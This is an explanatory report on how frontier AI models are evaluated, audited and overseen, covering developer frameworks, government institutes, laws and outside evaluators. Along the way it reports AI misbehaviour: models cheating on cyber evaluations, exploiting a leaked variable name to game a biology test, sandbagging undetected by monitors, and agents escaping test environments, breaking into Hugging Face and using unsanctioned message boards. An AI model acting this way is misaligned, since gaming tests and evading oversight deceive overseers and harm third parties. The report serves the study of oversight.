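# Who tests AI models, who publishes the results and who certifies them

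## What evaluating an AI model involves, and the jobs to be assigned

A frontier model is one of the most capable general-purpose AI models at a given time. A few companies, including OpenAI, Anthropic and Google, build most of these models. Before a frontier model goes on sale, and often for months afterwards, people test what it can do and how dangerous it might be. Some testers work for the developer, and others work for outside research firms, civilian government institutes or intelligence agencies. Lawmakers are starting to add licensed auditors. These groups work under different rules and do not all report to the same people.

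### What testers look for, and how

An evaluation is a structured test of what a model can do, how it behaves or how well its safeguards hold. In a capability test, the evaluator checks whether a model can, for example, break into a computer network or help a chemist with a dangerous synthesis. In a behaviour test, the evaluator watches what the model does without being told to. In September 2026 the AI Security Institute (UK AISI), the British government's model-testing body, reported that in simulations GPT-6 Astra, OpenAI's flagship model, carried out unsanctioned supply-chain attacks (attacks that reach a target through software it relies on) more often than earlier OpenAI models. Safeguards are the refusals, filters and monitors that a developer uses to prevent misuse of a capable model. Evaluators test them by trying to get past them, and in February 2026 UK AISI published an automated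 technique that does this even against the best-defended systems.

A good result in one kind of test implies little about the others. A model that can attack networks may refuse every request to do so, and a model that refuses harmful requests may still misbehave when it works on its own.

The cheapest kind of test is the benchmark, a fixed set of tasks with a scoring rule. Because the tasks stay the same, evaluators can use the scores to compare one model with the next, but the scores are much less useful for judging how dangerous a model is. RealityTest, a benchmark UK AISI released in June 2026, tests in five languages whether AI systems disclose that they are AI when users ask. *Assessing GPT-6 Astra*, by Irregular, a private firm that tests models for cyber risk, compares Astra with its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol, on a set of attacks against real software and hardware. The success rate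 rose from 14% to 63% on tasks marked easy, from 15% to 30% on medium ones and from 17% to 39% on hard ones, while neither model solved a task in the top grade. Both models did better on hard tasks than on medium ones, so the labels do not match how difficult the tasks are for AI models.

The Biden administration's *Executive Order 14110* (2023) defined red-teaming as organised testing to find weaknesses in an AI system, often in a closed setting and with the developer's help. Specialists act as attackers, without a fixed list of tasks, and report what they break. The result depends heavily on who they are and how long they have, and a team that finds no flaws has given only weak evidence that there are none.

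In a trial with human users, researchers give people a task and measure how much the model changes what they achieve or believe. UK AISI has run a pilot study of this kind on everyday office work. It has also run large experiments on how conversational AI persuades people, which appeared in *Science* in December 2025. Trials come closest to measuring what matters for misuse, which is what a person can do with the model that they could not do without it. They are slow, so a developer may have released a newer model before the results are in.

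The last kind is the simulated environment. For cyberattacks, evaluators use a cyber range, which AISI describes as an expert-built, simulated network of machines, services and vulnerabilities. The newest, Zero Energy, imitates the network of a fictional research company. Unlike earlier ranges, it has no attack path planted by its builders. UK AISI spent five months building it. Engadget's *OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra cracks UK's hardest cybersecurity test in five hours* reports that the institute predicted no model released in 2026 would solve it. GPT-6.2 Astra solved it in all 12 attempts, while GPT-5.6 Sol failed every time. Astra's fastest run took 5 hours and 18 minutes and cost about $50, and its median run took about 15 hours and cost $168.

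The Jakarta Post's *OpenAI models crack 'hardest' UK cybersecurity test* (2026) quotes the institute's warning to treat the result as "a floor, not a ceiling". That is fair as a description of the model's raw capability, since the evaluators might have got more out of it with more effort. But the simulated company had no defence team, and the evaluators had switched off the safeguards that normally stop the model from helping with attacks. The result is therefore a poor guide to what a member of the public could do to a well-guarded company with the version on sale.

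All four kinds of test also depend on the setup. Evaluators run a model through a harness, the software and tools that let it act, and decide how much elicitation to do, meaning how hard to work at getting its best performance. UK AISI found in 2026 that raising the limit on computing power changes both the measured capability of AI agents and the apparent speed of progress. It also found that models cheated in every one of its cyber capability evaluations. Whoever runs the test chooses the setup, and a reader who sees only the score cannot tell what they chose.

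### Evaluation, audit, certification and accreditation

People often use these four words interchangeably. Zero Energy was an evaluation because somebody ran a model and recorded what happened.

An audit checks a developer's claims or practices against stated criteria, so a dangerous model can pass if the criteria are weak. It may or may not include running the model. In September 2026 the heads of six technology companies signed a voluntary accord at the White House. CBS News' *Trump announces formation of AI "Super Intelligence Force"* lists internal evaluations, audits by an external firm and reviews by each company's board among the accord's controls. The external firm would check whether a company's controls work as the company claims.

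Certification is a formal statement by an authorised body that a product or organisation meets a standard. For example, such a body could certify that a developer's protections against theft of its models meet a named security standard. The certificate would cover only those protections, not what the models can do.

Accreditation is official confirmation that an auditor or certifier is competent and independent. *Britain's AI Assurance Approach Needs a Second Act* (Cavanaugh and Camilleri, 2026) proposes that the UK Accreditation Service "certify" firms that meet government requirements for testing models used in critical infrastructure. "Accredit" is the better word, because the service would be vouching for the firms, not for any model.

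### The six jobs

Any arrangement for testing AI models, however informal, has to assign six jobs. The first two are writing the standard, which sets out what to test and how, and running the test. The third is judging the result against a threshold, the level of measured capability at which extra precautions or a special legal status apply. The fourth is publishing the results, which includes choosing what to leave out, and the fifth is certifying, where anyone does it. The sixth is deciding whether the model goes on sale.

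One body can do several of these jobs. The Associated Press points out in *Staff at the US center for AI safety* that a single federal agency crash-tests cars in the United States, publishes the data and sets national safety standards. There is no equivalent agency for AI.

Executive Order 14110, which President Biden signed on 30 October 2023, was the first American attempt to assign some of these jobs. It required the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), the government's measurement agency, to write guidelines for red-teaming within 270 days. It also used the Defense Production Act, a law about national defence supplies, to require developers to run the tests and report the results to the federal government. Until the guidelines existed, developers had to report any red-teaming they had done on biological weapons, software vulnerabilities, influence over real or virtual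 events, and self-replication.

The reporting duty at first applied to any model trained with more than 10²⁶ computing operations, or more than 10²³ if trained mainly on biological sequences. These thresholds determined who had to report but did not define a bad result, and the reporting rules gave the government no power to block a release. The order dealt with the first two jobs and left most of the others with the developer.

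The first government institutes date from the same weeks. Britain founded its AI Safety Institute in November 2023, and the United States announced its own at the British AI summit that month, according to the EA Crux Project's *US AI Safety Institute*. The two institutes agreed in April 2024 to test models jointly, and late that year they examined an upgraded Claude 3.5 Sonnet and OpenAI's o1 before release. President Trump repealed Biden's order in January 2025, and the British body became the AI Security Institute on 14 February. In June, Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick turned the American one into the Center for AI Standards and Innovation, or CAISI (NIST, 2025). He complained that others had used national security as a guise for "censorship and regulations" (CDO Magazine), but the centre kept the task of evaluating capabilities and risks. In autumn 2026, after Trump told the government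 to say "super intelligence" instead of "artificial intelligence", it became the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence, or CAISSI.

### Who does each job today

The American centre relies on developers' consent. NIST's *Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI)* lists its tasks as making voluntary agreements with developers, running unclassified evaluations of national security risks such as cyber and biological threats, and helping industry write voluntary standards. UK AISI likewise has no legal power to make a company hand over a model, as Cavanaugh and Camilleri note. The European Union has gone furthest in law. Its AI Act of 2024 requires developers of the most powerful general-purpose models to evaluate them, under the supervision of the European Commission's AI Office.

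The table shows the position in early December 2026.

| Job | United States | United Kingdom | European Union |
|---|---|---|---|
| Writing the standard | CAISSI and the rest of NIST, as voluntary guidance | No binding standard; UK AISI is preparing proposals for international ones | Lawmakers, in the AI Act; a voluntary code of practice fills in the detail |
| Running the test | The developer; CAISSI and independent evaluators by agreement; intelligence and defence agencies for some models | The developer; UK AISI and independent evaluators by agreement | The developer, as a legal duty; the AI Office may also test |
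| Judging against a threshold | The developer, using its own thresholds; a classified cyber threshold applies under Executive Order 14409 | The developer, using its own thresholds | The developer, for risk; the Commission, for which models carry the strictest duties |
| Publishing | The developer; CAISSI has stopped publishing its test reports | The developer; UK AISI, for results it chooses to release | The developer; the AI Office receives fuller reports than the public |
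| Certifying | Nobody at federal level | Nobody | Nobody for general-purpose models; authorised bodies certify some high-risk products |
| Deciding on release | The developer | The developer | The developer; the Commission can restrict or recall a model |

The entry on CAISSI's publishing needs a qualification, because the centre has stopped publishing test results but still does some of its standards work in public. The Associated Press reported in November 2026 that the centre had stopped publishing its research, and that Congress had started asking in August why its reports on AI systems had stopped. But NIST's news list includes a guidance document from the centre, under its new name, on preparing for incidents during training and evaluation.

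In Britain, a parliamentary committee has now raised the gaps in the table. *Guardrails for growth* (2026), from the Business, Innovation, Science and Trade Committee, lists several things missing from British policy, including statutory powers for model access, independent verification of safety claims, and a power to stop. The government has so far relied on persuasion. In 10 Downing Street's *We need to draw a line in the sand*, the Prime Minister, Andy Burnham, asks companies to be transparent and offers them independent evaluation by UK AISI.

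### One model, from the end of training to release

A company in California has just finished training a hypothetical model called Larch. The company's own staff run benchmarks on it, attack its safeguards and compare the results with thresholds the company set for itself. The company holds almost all the information about Larch and will never release some of it, such as the scores of earlier versions, the tests that staff abandoned and the argument over whether a borderline result counted. It may also use Larch for its own research without having to tell outsiders, and the British committee lists controls on internal deployment as another gap.

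The company first shares information with another body when it gives outsiders access to the model. It may send Larch to CAISSI, to UK AISI and to a private evaluator, each under a separate agreement, with as much documentation as it chooses to share. It may also withhold access. *Anthropic did not submit Mythos 5.1 to UK AI Security Institute* (Jones, 2026) reported that Anthropic had released Claude Mythos 5.1 without submitting it to the British institute, the first time it had done so. Later in September, *OpenAI and Anthropic could withhold new AI models* (Kelly, 2026) described reports that neither company would let the institute test its new models. Cavanaugh and Camilleri attribute this to a White House request that the companies wait until US agencies had finished their own reviews. The companies restored access after 17 days. A request from the US government can therefore determine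 whether Britain tests Larch.

When the outside testers finish, they send their findings to the company, which needs them to fix problems. A government institute may also brief its ministers. TRT Haber's *OpenAI'ın yeni yapay zeka modeli*, a Turkish news report on the Zero Energy test, says the Prime Minister had the findings before he spoke publicly about AI on 30 November 2026, a day before the institute published them.

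Meanwhile, the company keeps changing Larch. It adds filters, retrains the model on the failures that testers found, and may release a version that no outsider has tested. In one real case, OpenAI said that UK AISI had examined a pre-release version of GPT-6.2 Astra and that the public version had stricter safeguards. Such changes may well make a model safer, but outsiders who tested the earlier version must rely on the company's word for that.

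When the company decides to release the model, it publishes a system card, its own report on the model's tests, risks and safeguards. The company chooses how the card describes the outside testers' findings. If it has signed the EU's code of practice, it must also send the AI Office a longer report, most of which the public will not see. UK AISI may publish its own findings, though perhaps only after the first customers have started using the model. Its findings on GPT-6.2 Astra came out about two weeks after the model did. If CAISSI tested Larch, the government may never publish the results.

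### Why the assignment matters

At every step in Larch's path, the developer knows more than anyone else. It has the training data, the earlier versions and the computing power to repeat a test a thousand times. It also has the most to gain from a good result, because a bad one can delay a product in which it has invested heavily. Outsiders have less at stake but depend on the developer for access. The heads of Anthropic and OpenAI have both promoted independent evaluation firms, but the Associated Press observes that the companies can limit those firms' access or stop using them. An evaluator hired by the developer also depends on it for payment.

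There is a good case for letting developers test their own models. They know where their model is weak, they can start before training ends, and an accident would badly hurt them too. They don't always resist outside checks either. OpenAI has asked American policymakers to give CAISI more money and support. But these are mainly reasons for developers to run the tests. They are much weaker reasons for the same company to set the threshold, decide whether its model has crossed it and choose what the public reads.

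Giving those jobs to a government does not remove conflicts of interest either. Two former officials told the Associated Press that CAISSI staff had recently been asked to report informally to a White House office. Critics fear that the centre's findings could be softened to suit the industry, while others expect the new arrangement to bring the centre more prominence and perhaps more funding.

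## Developers testing their own models

A developer's testing starts from its safety framework, a document in which the company names the dangers it will look for, sets thresholds for them and lists the precautions it will take. OpenAI's is the Preparedness Framework, and Anthropic's is the Responsible Scaling Policy. Both companies wrote their frameworks before any law required them to and have since changed them.

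### How a company assesses its own model

OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025) covers biological and chemical capabilities, cyber capabilities, and self-improvement, meaning the ability to speed up AI research. It sets thresholds called High and Critical. In biology, a model reaches High if it could help a novice pursue a known pathogen, and Critical if it could help an expert pursue a new one.

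Nobody can directly test whether a model could help someone make a weapon, because the experiment would involve making one. Staff test related skills instead, such as spotting the mistake in a laboratory protocol, and set an "indicative threshold" for each test, a score above which they treat the result as a warning. For some tests they use a version of the model trained not to refuse, since a refusal can hide what the model knows. They then use their judgement to weigh the scores alongside the opinions of experts.

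The company also designs and tests the safeguards. According to OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026), an internal Safety Advisory Group makes a recommendation, and the company's leadership decides whether the safeguards are good enough for launch. Both rely on an internal report about the safeguards. The Decoder reported in 2025 that OpenAI planned to publish such reports with each new model. For Astra, OpenAI published only a summary, which left out details it thought could help attackers.

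### How OpenAI decided that Astra was "Critical"

On 6 August 2026, OpenAI concluded that it could no longer rule out that its unreleased model Astra had reached the Critical level of cyber capability. It announced this the next day in *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026). On 1 September, *Path to Astra* (2026) confirmed that Astra had reached that level, the first model to which OpenAI had given that label. OpenAI began releasing the model two days later.

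A model reaches this threshold if it can find and exploit zero-days (flaws unknown to the program's makers) in many well-defended critical systems without human help. It also reaches the threshold if it can devise and carry out a new kind of attack on a well-defended target when given only a broad goal.

OpenAI first tested Astra on ExploitBench, which contains 41 known flaws in V8, the part of the Chrome browser that runs JavaScript. Astra scored 100% even at the lowest reasoning effort tested, but the score was a poor guide to its ability because the model may have learned about some of the flaws in training. In one task, it failed to exploit the assigned flaw, then recalled a different published one and exploited that instead. OpenAI therefore built a second test from 20 serious V8 flaws that became public after Astra's knowledge cutoff. Astra again did far better than GPT-5.6 Sol, and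 it discovered and exploited two previously unknown flaws (zero-days) during the test.

The most important evidence came from attacks on real software in a laboratory. OpenAI's experts supervised for safety but could not offer ideas or steer the research. Astra, working with up to 64 subordinate agents, took 29 hours to break into a browser. OpenAI then found that this copy lacked some of the official release's protections, so it asked Astra to adapt the attack to that release, which took another 12 hours. In a separate test, Astra found several previously unknown flaws in a hardened operating system and used one to gain higher privileges within 12 hours.

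OpenAI could have used either of two facts to justify keeping its model at the High level. The first condition refers to "many" hardened systems, while the card describes expert-led results for a browser and an operating system. Irregular, the outside firm that also tested Astra, saw no successful attack on a fully hardened target. OpenAI still chose the stricter label, which is good evidence that self-assessment can work.

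The decision about safeguards is harder to assess. OpenAI announced in the same post that Astra was Critical and that its safeguards were sufficient, so it judged both the danger and its own remedy. As evidence, it reported that Astra refused 91.5% of a set of cyber jailbreaks (prompts designed to get round a model's refusals), compared with 59% for GPT-5.6 Sol. Four private firms also looked for jailbreaks and found none that met OpenAI's criteria for severity. But OpenAI wrote those criteria, and its own searches found new jailbreaks that produced help with exploits, for which it says it put fixes in place.

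### The chemical and biological thresholds

The card gives more numbers for biology than for most subjects, so readers can see how the developer used the scores to reach a verdict. The table shows Astra's results. The figures in brackets count refusals as correct answers, which gives a cautious upper estimate of the model's ability.

| Test | Astra | Indicative threshold |
|---|---|---|
| **High level** | | |
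| Troubleshooting virology experiments | 55.8% (63.1%) | 31% |
| Correcting published protocols | 41.4% (45.4%) | 54% |
| Hands-on knowledge that is hard to find in print | 63.3% (90.0%) | 80% |
| Correcting unpublished protocols | 48.4% (63.5%) | 36.4% |
| **Critical level** | | |
| Predicting whether a modified virus shell will package | 0.528 | 0.600 |
| Predicting how mutations change a protein | 0.40 | 0.60 |
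| Predicting which animal cells a coronavirus can enter | 0.45 | 0.75 |
| Predicting how a bacterial virus will evolve (lower is better) | 12.58 | 9.40 |

Astra exceeded three of the four High thresholds and none of the Critical ones. OpenAI therefore kept its High safeguards in place as a precaution. Astra's score on the third test exceeded the threshold only because of the adjustment for refusals. A company that wanted a lower rating could have reported the unadjusted score.

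The thresholds for the High level are better founded than those for the Critical level. They come from the performance of human experts, such as the 12 PhD scientists who attempted the unpublished protocols. The Critical tests have no comparable baseline. For three of them, OpenAI relied mainly on internal discussion and a survey of 14 outside experts, and it expects to change both the methods and the thresholds. The tasks also differ from the danger they are meant to represent. One, for example, uses viruses that infect only bacteria. Scores below the thresholds provide some reassurance, but they can't rule out that Astra could help an expert design a pathogen.

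OpenAI also retired two older tests at the Critical level. In one, the model had to pick the single protein out of five that would bind to a target, without being told that there was only one. Some interim versions of the model worked out that there was only one from the name of a variable in the test software, which contained "single_true". OpenAI could find this leak because it had the transcripts. Someone who saw only the scores, zero for Astra and 7.6% for GPT-5.6 Sol, would not know about it and might think that Astra was worse at biology.

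Anthropic similarly concluded in its September 2026 system card for Claude Opus 5.5 that the model had reached one of the company's thresholds for chemical and biological weapons but not the next, which concerns novel weapons. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5.1 and Claude Mythos 5.1 describes one model released in two forms. Fable, the form for general use, has extra safeguards that block some work in biology and cybersecurity.

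Anthropic often assesses a new model by comparing it with an older one. Its *System Card* (2026) for Claude Opus 4.8 concluded that the model did not advance the frontier beyond the company's most capable model. Its *System Card* (2026) for Claude Opus 5 says that Opus 5 is not more capable overall than Fable 5, whose alignment risk (the risk that a model pursues aims its developer did not intend) Anthropic had rated very low. This saves a lot of repeated work, but any mistake in the assessment of Fable 5 carries over to Opus 5. In the earlier *Claude Opus 4.6*, the blogger thezvi agreed with the release of Opus 4.6 but thought that Anthropic's process was "breaking down" and could not be relied on to give the right answer for Opus 5.

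### Why developers are well placed to test

The best argument for self-testing is that developers have greater access than outsiders. OpenAI's testers could read Astra's chain of thought, the text in which a model reasons before it answers, and the internal rules its safeguards follow, neither of which ordinary users can see. One part of the automated search for jailbreaks used the equivalent of about 200,000 hours of computing on an A100, a chip widely used for AI. OpenAI also ran a test that an outsider would need its code to repeat. It rebuilt parts of its internal systems in isolation and told Astra to sabotage them, for example by disabling monitoring or moving the model's protected files.

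Developers can also keep hazardous details private. OpenAI reported Astra's zero-days to the makers of the affected software and left the product names out of its card because the flaws might not have been patched yet. Sharing such details with outside testers increases the risk of a leak.

Companies do sometimes publish bad news, including results that cast doubt on testing itself. The Astra card reports that the model, when instructed to, could deliberately perform badly in an evaluation without being caught, even by monitors built to detect this. Astra also had far more control over its chain of thought than earlier models. When its reasoning was 750 to 1,250 tokens long (a token is a word or part of one), it followed instructions about how to write that reasoning in 60.9% of cases, compared with 16.1% for GPT-5.6 Sol. If models learn to disguise their reasoning, developers will find out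 less from their privileged access to it.

The strongest evidence in favour of self-testing is that it has led a developer to withhold a model. Reuters' *OpenAI shelves new AI model after internal safety tests, WSJ reports* (2026) described how OpenAI dropped the planned October release of GPT-6.1 Astra because the model had not reliably stayed within its authorised scope in internal tests. However, OpenAI was under heavy scrutiny at the time, after its agents had escaped from test environments, and it is unclear whether a company under less pressure would have done the same.

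In-house testing also carries risks. In July 2026, during a cyber evaluation, OpenAI's agents broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. OpenAI found that the agents were running on GPT-5.6 Sol and a more capable unreleased model, both with reduced refusals on cyber tasks. The following month, in *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026), the company acknowledged that its monitoring had not covered all training and other use of models with tools. It paused some training for two weeks and extended the monitoring, which it estimated would use about 20% as much computing power as the monitored work.

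### Moving the threshold

A company that writes its own rules can loosen them when they become inconvenient. Fortune (2025) reported that OpenAI had promised not to release any model that presented more than a "medium risk". OpenAI replaced this limit in April 2025, arguing in *Our updated Preparedness Framework* (2025) that safety would increasingly depend on having the right safeguards in place. This is reasonable, since a capable model with strong safeguards may be less dangerous in use than a weaker model with none. But the change also replaces a fairly simple limit with a judgement about whether the safeguards are sufficient.

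According to The Decoder, the 2025 framework also lets OpenAI adjust its requirements if a rival releases a high-risk model without comparable protections, provided that the overall level of risk does not rise. OpenAI would also decide whether that condition is met.

Even an unchanged rule can turn out to be looser than it looked. In February 2026, GPT-5.3-Codex became the first model that OpenAI treated as High in cybersecurity. Safety experts claimed that the company had skipped precautions its framework required against misaligned behaviour. OpenAI replied that these applied only when high cyber risk came "in conjunction with" an ability to work independently for long periods, which it said the model had not shown. Fortune (2026) returned to the dispute after the Hugging Face incident, in which the agents reportedly worked on their own for days. OpenAI may have read its rule correctly,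 but no outside body was responsible for deciding whether it had.

Anthropic made the clearest retreat when it rewrote its Responsible Scaling Policy that same month. Semafor's *Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development* (2026) reports that the company gave up its pledge to pause development if it lacked adequate safeguards. Under the new policy, it would not pause if it had no significant lead over a competitor. A careful developer who stops alone may let a less careful one take the lead. This argument has some force, but it applied just as much when Anthropic made the pledge. Outsiders had treated the pledge as a limit on the company, but Anthropic could remove it without anyone else's consent.

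Changes to a company's safety rules do not always weaken them. After the Hugging Face incident, Axios' *OpenAI to rewrite its safety rules post-Hugging Face* (2026) reported that OpenAI was rewriting its framework, and the company has already added controls on training and internal use. Rules left unchanged since 2025 would not have covered dangers that appeared in 2026. However, the freedom to correct bad rules also lets a company drop rules it finds burdensome.

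### How complete system cards are

System cards change after publication. On 9 September, six days after Astra's release, OpenAI added caveats to the card's alignment section, including that a lack of observed failures does not establish that the model is reliable elsewhere. It also removed a comparison chart it considered confusing. On 22 September, when many customers would already have chosen the model, it corrected Astra's scores on a set of health tests that it had run with the wrong settings.

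Small edits can matter too. The change log in Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Opus 4.6 records that Anthropic corrected a commitment made in an earlier card, changing "all future models" above a certain capability to "all future frontier models" to match the original wording. Dated logs like these are good practice because they let readers see what a company changed, but they don't show what it never published. In Anthropic's report on the catastrophic risks of its models, the table of contents lists one appendix only as redacted.

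*The 2025 Foundation Model Transparency Index*, by outside researchers Wan, Klyman, Kapoor and colleagues, scored 13 companies on 100 indicators of what they disclose about how they build their models, what the models can do and how people use them. The average score was 40 out of 100, down from 58 a year earlier. IBM scored 95, while xAI and Midjourney scored 14. The researchers had changed the indicators and added companies, so the fall does not mean that every developer became more secretive. The index also measures disclosure, not the quality of the tests, so a company could score well by publishing a great deal about weak tests.

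The Future of Life Institute, a campaign group that works on AI risk, looked more directly at safety in its *AI Safety Index* of summer 2025. It graded seven companies, and only Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind reported substantive testing for dangerous capabilities linked to large-scale harm. The long cards described above therefore come from the more open developers and are a poor guide to what others do.

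### What California and New York require

California turned parts of this practice into law with SB 53, the Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act, which took effect in January 2026. Its main duties apply to companies that have trained a model with more than 10²⁶ computing operations and have annual revenue above $500 million. They must publish a safety framework explaining, among other things, how they set and assess thresholds for catastrophic risk, choose precautions and handle risks from using models internally. The law defines a catastrophic risk as one that could contribute to more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion in damage, in a single incident involving certain kinds of dangerous behaviour.

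When the company releases a new frontier model, it must also publish a report summarising its assessment of those risks, the results and the role of outside evaluators. A system card can serve as this report. The company may remove trade secrets and details that would endanger security, but it must describe in general terms what it removed and why, and keep the full version for five years. It also sends the state regular, unpublished summaries of the risks from internal use.

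SB 53 leaves developers to decide where to put a threshold, which tests to run and what score is too high. A company can weaken its framework if it publishes the new version and its reasons within 30 days. But while a framework is in force, the company has to follow it, and it must not make materially false or misleading statements about catastrophic risk. The argument over GPT-5.3-Codex, a month after the law took effect, is the kind of dispute California's attorney general could now take to court. The maximum penalty is $1 million per violation, which is small for a company of OpenAI's size, so the threat of a public case may matter more than the fine.

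New York's RAISE Act takes effect on 1 January 2027. Like California's law, it requires large developers to publish their safety protocols but lets them choose the tests and thresholds. Developers must report a serious safety incident within 72 hours, while California usually allows 15 days. Fines can reach $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for later ones. The law also creates an oversight office in the state's Department of Financial Services.

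## Independent evaluators: access, payment and the right to publish

California's law requires large developers to describe the role outside evaluators played in their tests, but it does not require them to use outside evaluators. A developer can therefore choose whether to invite outsiders, whom to invite, and what to let them see and publish. The value of a favourable report depends heavily on those choices.

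Independent evaluators are organisations outside both the developer and the government. METR (Model Evaluation and Threat Research), an American nonprofit, studies what AI agents can do on their own and whether developers could lose control of them. Apollo Research specialises in scheming, in which a model secretly works against its developer to pursue unintended goals. SecureBio, another nonprofit, tests for biological risks. Irregular, the private firm that tested Astra's hacking skills, was called Pattern Labs until 2025. Transluce makes tools for studying how AI agents behave. Most of these groups are small. They worked in a "relatively sleepy corner" of the industry until autumn 2026, according to *AIs quiet safety gatekeepers are stepping into the spotlight* (2026), a CNBC report reposted by Formosa Deportiva.

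The Frontier Model Forum (2025), an association of developers, says that outside assessments can confirm a company's own findings, bring in an independent method and supply extra expertise. A company can benefit from the expertise even if the public never hears about it, but confirmation is useful to the public only if the evaluator was also free to report that the company was wrong.

### From invitation to publication

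Usually, the developer first invites an evaluator. The two sides then sign a contract that sets the questions, the model version, the dates, the evaluator's access and the confidentiality rules. OpenAI told the Future of Life Institute (2025) that outside assessors of its 2025 model o3 had received early checkpoints (copies saved during training) as well as the final launch candidates.

Evaluators can have considerable freedom within their contracts. OpenAI's *Strengthening safety with external testing* describes open-ended work in which outside teams use their own methods to assess one kind of risk. For GPT-5, the subjects included long autonomous tasks, deception, laboratory planning and offensive hacking. Evaluators' time is more limited, since they may have to finish before a launch date they do not control.

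The developer often sees the draft report before publication. It can then correct mistakes and remove confidential details, but also press for more favorable wording. Some evaluators publish their own reports separately from the developer's system card, as SecureBio did after testing GPT-5.5.

An evaluator can also review a developer's reasoning without testing a model. In May 2026, METR (2026) published a review of the section of Anthropic's February risk report on models automating research and development. METR's *Updated Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section* (2026) explains that its staff read five passages that Anthropic had removed from the public version, along with a draft of an internal review. Anthropic also answered more than two dozen questions. METR published both its original review and an updated one that took account of changes it expected Anthropic to make to the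 report, and it promised a further review if the final changes affected its opinion. Readers could therefore compare the two versions and see what had changed during the exchange, which they cannot do when the only public document is a finished system card.

### What each grade of access can reveal

With black-box access, an evaluator can send queries to a model and read its answers but cannot look inside it. Most outside audits of leading models were done this way in 2024, when *Black-Box Access is Insufficient for Rigorous AI Audits* (Casper, Ezell and colleagues, 2024) argued that evaluators needed more access. An evaluator can try only a tiny share of all possible prompts. If none of those tried produces a dangerous answer, the model may be safe or the search may have been poor, and the evaluator can seldom tell which from the answers alone.

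Casper and colleagues contrast this with white-box access, which includes the model's weights, the numbers set during training that determine its behaviour. An evaluator with the weights can calculate which changes to a prompt are most likely to make the model fail. They can also train the model a little further to bring out abilities that earlier training had suppressed, or study its internal activity for signs of what it is doing. The same paper calls access to code, training data, documents and internal test results "outside-the-box" access. It lets an evaluator check how the company built the model and aim tests at its likely weak points.

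*From Transparency to Accountability and Back* (2024) gives the best case for black-box testing. It treats queries as the minimum for any informative audit, because they produce evidence about the actual system, work on any kind of model and carry fewer risks than deeper access. It also argues that the results reflect how the system would behave in practice, but this argument is weaker now than it was in 2024. Some models can recognise a test and behave differently during it, and an evaluator who sees only the model's answers cannot tell whether it would give customers the same ones.

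One of the two common intermediate grades of access is a version of the model with some or all of its safeguards switched off. This lets evaluators measure abilities that refusals would hide, as developers do in their own tests. A full assessment also needs the ordinary version, since that is what customers will use.

The other grade of access adds the model's reasoning traces. An outsider with only the scores would have missed the leaked variable name that spoiled one of OpenAI's biology tests, while someone reading the traces could see the model work out the trick. Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI gave METR their most capable internal models, with raw reasoning traces, for its *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026). If models learn to disguise their reasoning, evaluators who rely on traces will face the same problem as developers.

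Evaluators can learn things from documents and interviews that no test of a model can show, such as whether a company's monitors cover all internal use and what staff do when an alarm goes off. Apollo Research's *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026) argues that many risks depend on such procedures as much as on the model, and that some of the worst dangers may arise while a company is using a model internally, long before release. According to Apollo, tests of the final version could not have caught the problem behind the Hugging Face break-in, because the problem arose much earlier in development. This is a convincing argument against testing only at the end, but it doesn't show that evaluators inside the company would have prevented the break-in, since they would have had to look at the right records in time.

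### The terms of METR's investigation at OpenAI

METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) describes in unusual detail the terms of the investigation that followed the break-in, including those that weakened it.

The agreement that OpenAI and METR reached on 29 July 2026 listed seven questions about which models took part, what instructions they had, what they did and why. Six resembled questions that METR had proposed for such cases, and OpenAI asked for the seventh, on whether the benchmark had contributed to the behaviour. OpenAI also set the period, from 26 June to 13 July. This left out unsanctioned message boards that agents had used during training since May, and a compromise of OpenAI's own systems that continued after 13 July. The agreement also excluded OpenAI's safeguards and the quality of its internal investigation.

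Two METR staff and a researcher from Redwood Research, another AI safety group, planned to spend two days at OpenAI. They began with about 285 transcripts that OpenAI had assembled by searching for signs of the intrusion. OpenAI invited them back twice, for a total of six days, and on the last visit gave them 1,196 transcripts from a simpler and broader search. METR substantially expanded and revised its report after each return visit. OpenAI deserves credit for the extra visits, but METR had no right to insist on them, and its report would have been much less complete without them.

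The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident, METR urges independent root-cause investigations* reports that METR wanted outside experts to be able to run the models involved and analyse their training data after such incidents. At OpenAI, METR could not query the main model, which OpenAI said it had also closed to its own researchers. How training had produced the behaviour was out of scope. METR spoke in some depth with nine OpenAI researchers and could request data, but it could not search OpenAI's systems itself.

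OpenAI could remove any non-public information from the published report. In return, METR could describe the scope and terms of its work. METR also put a statement at the top of the report saying whether the cuts mattered to its conclusions. The private version contained more than 100 raw excerpts from the agents' reasoning. OpenAI limited the public version to 30, so METR paraphrased some of the others and labeled them as such.

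METR takes no fees for such work, but it accepted free use of OpenAI's models, worth roughly $400,000, because people could not read so many long transcripts in six days. Agents running on GPT-5.6 Sol, one of the models that had taken part in the attack, did most of the reading. METR warned that these agents made errors and that it could not rule out that they were deliberately deceptive.

METR's investigators wrote in a footnote that, while drafting and negotiating cuts, they were aware they might discourage developers from inviting outsiders after future incidents. They said this affected some of their judgement calls, but they stood by their conclusions. Refusing a fee removes one source of pressure, but an evaluator that needs developers to invite it back still has a reason to be tactful.

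### Who chooses the evaluator, and who pays

When a developer both picks and pays its evaluator, the evaluator can lose work by reporting bad news. Anthropic acknowledged this problem in September 2026, when it chose the consulting firm Accenture as an evaluator. Stanciuc's *Anthropic is funding its own independent evaluator* (2026) reports that Anthropic will pay Accenture but says pooled or government funding would be better. Anthropic and Accenture each expect to invest at least $1 billion over five years in building up this kind of work, according to Anthropic's *Partnering with Accenture on embedded evaluation* (2026).

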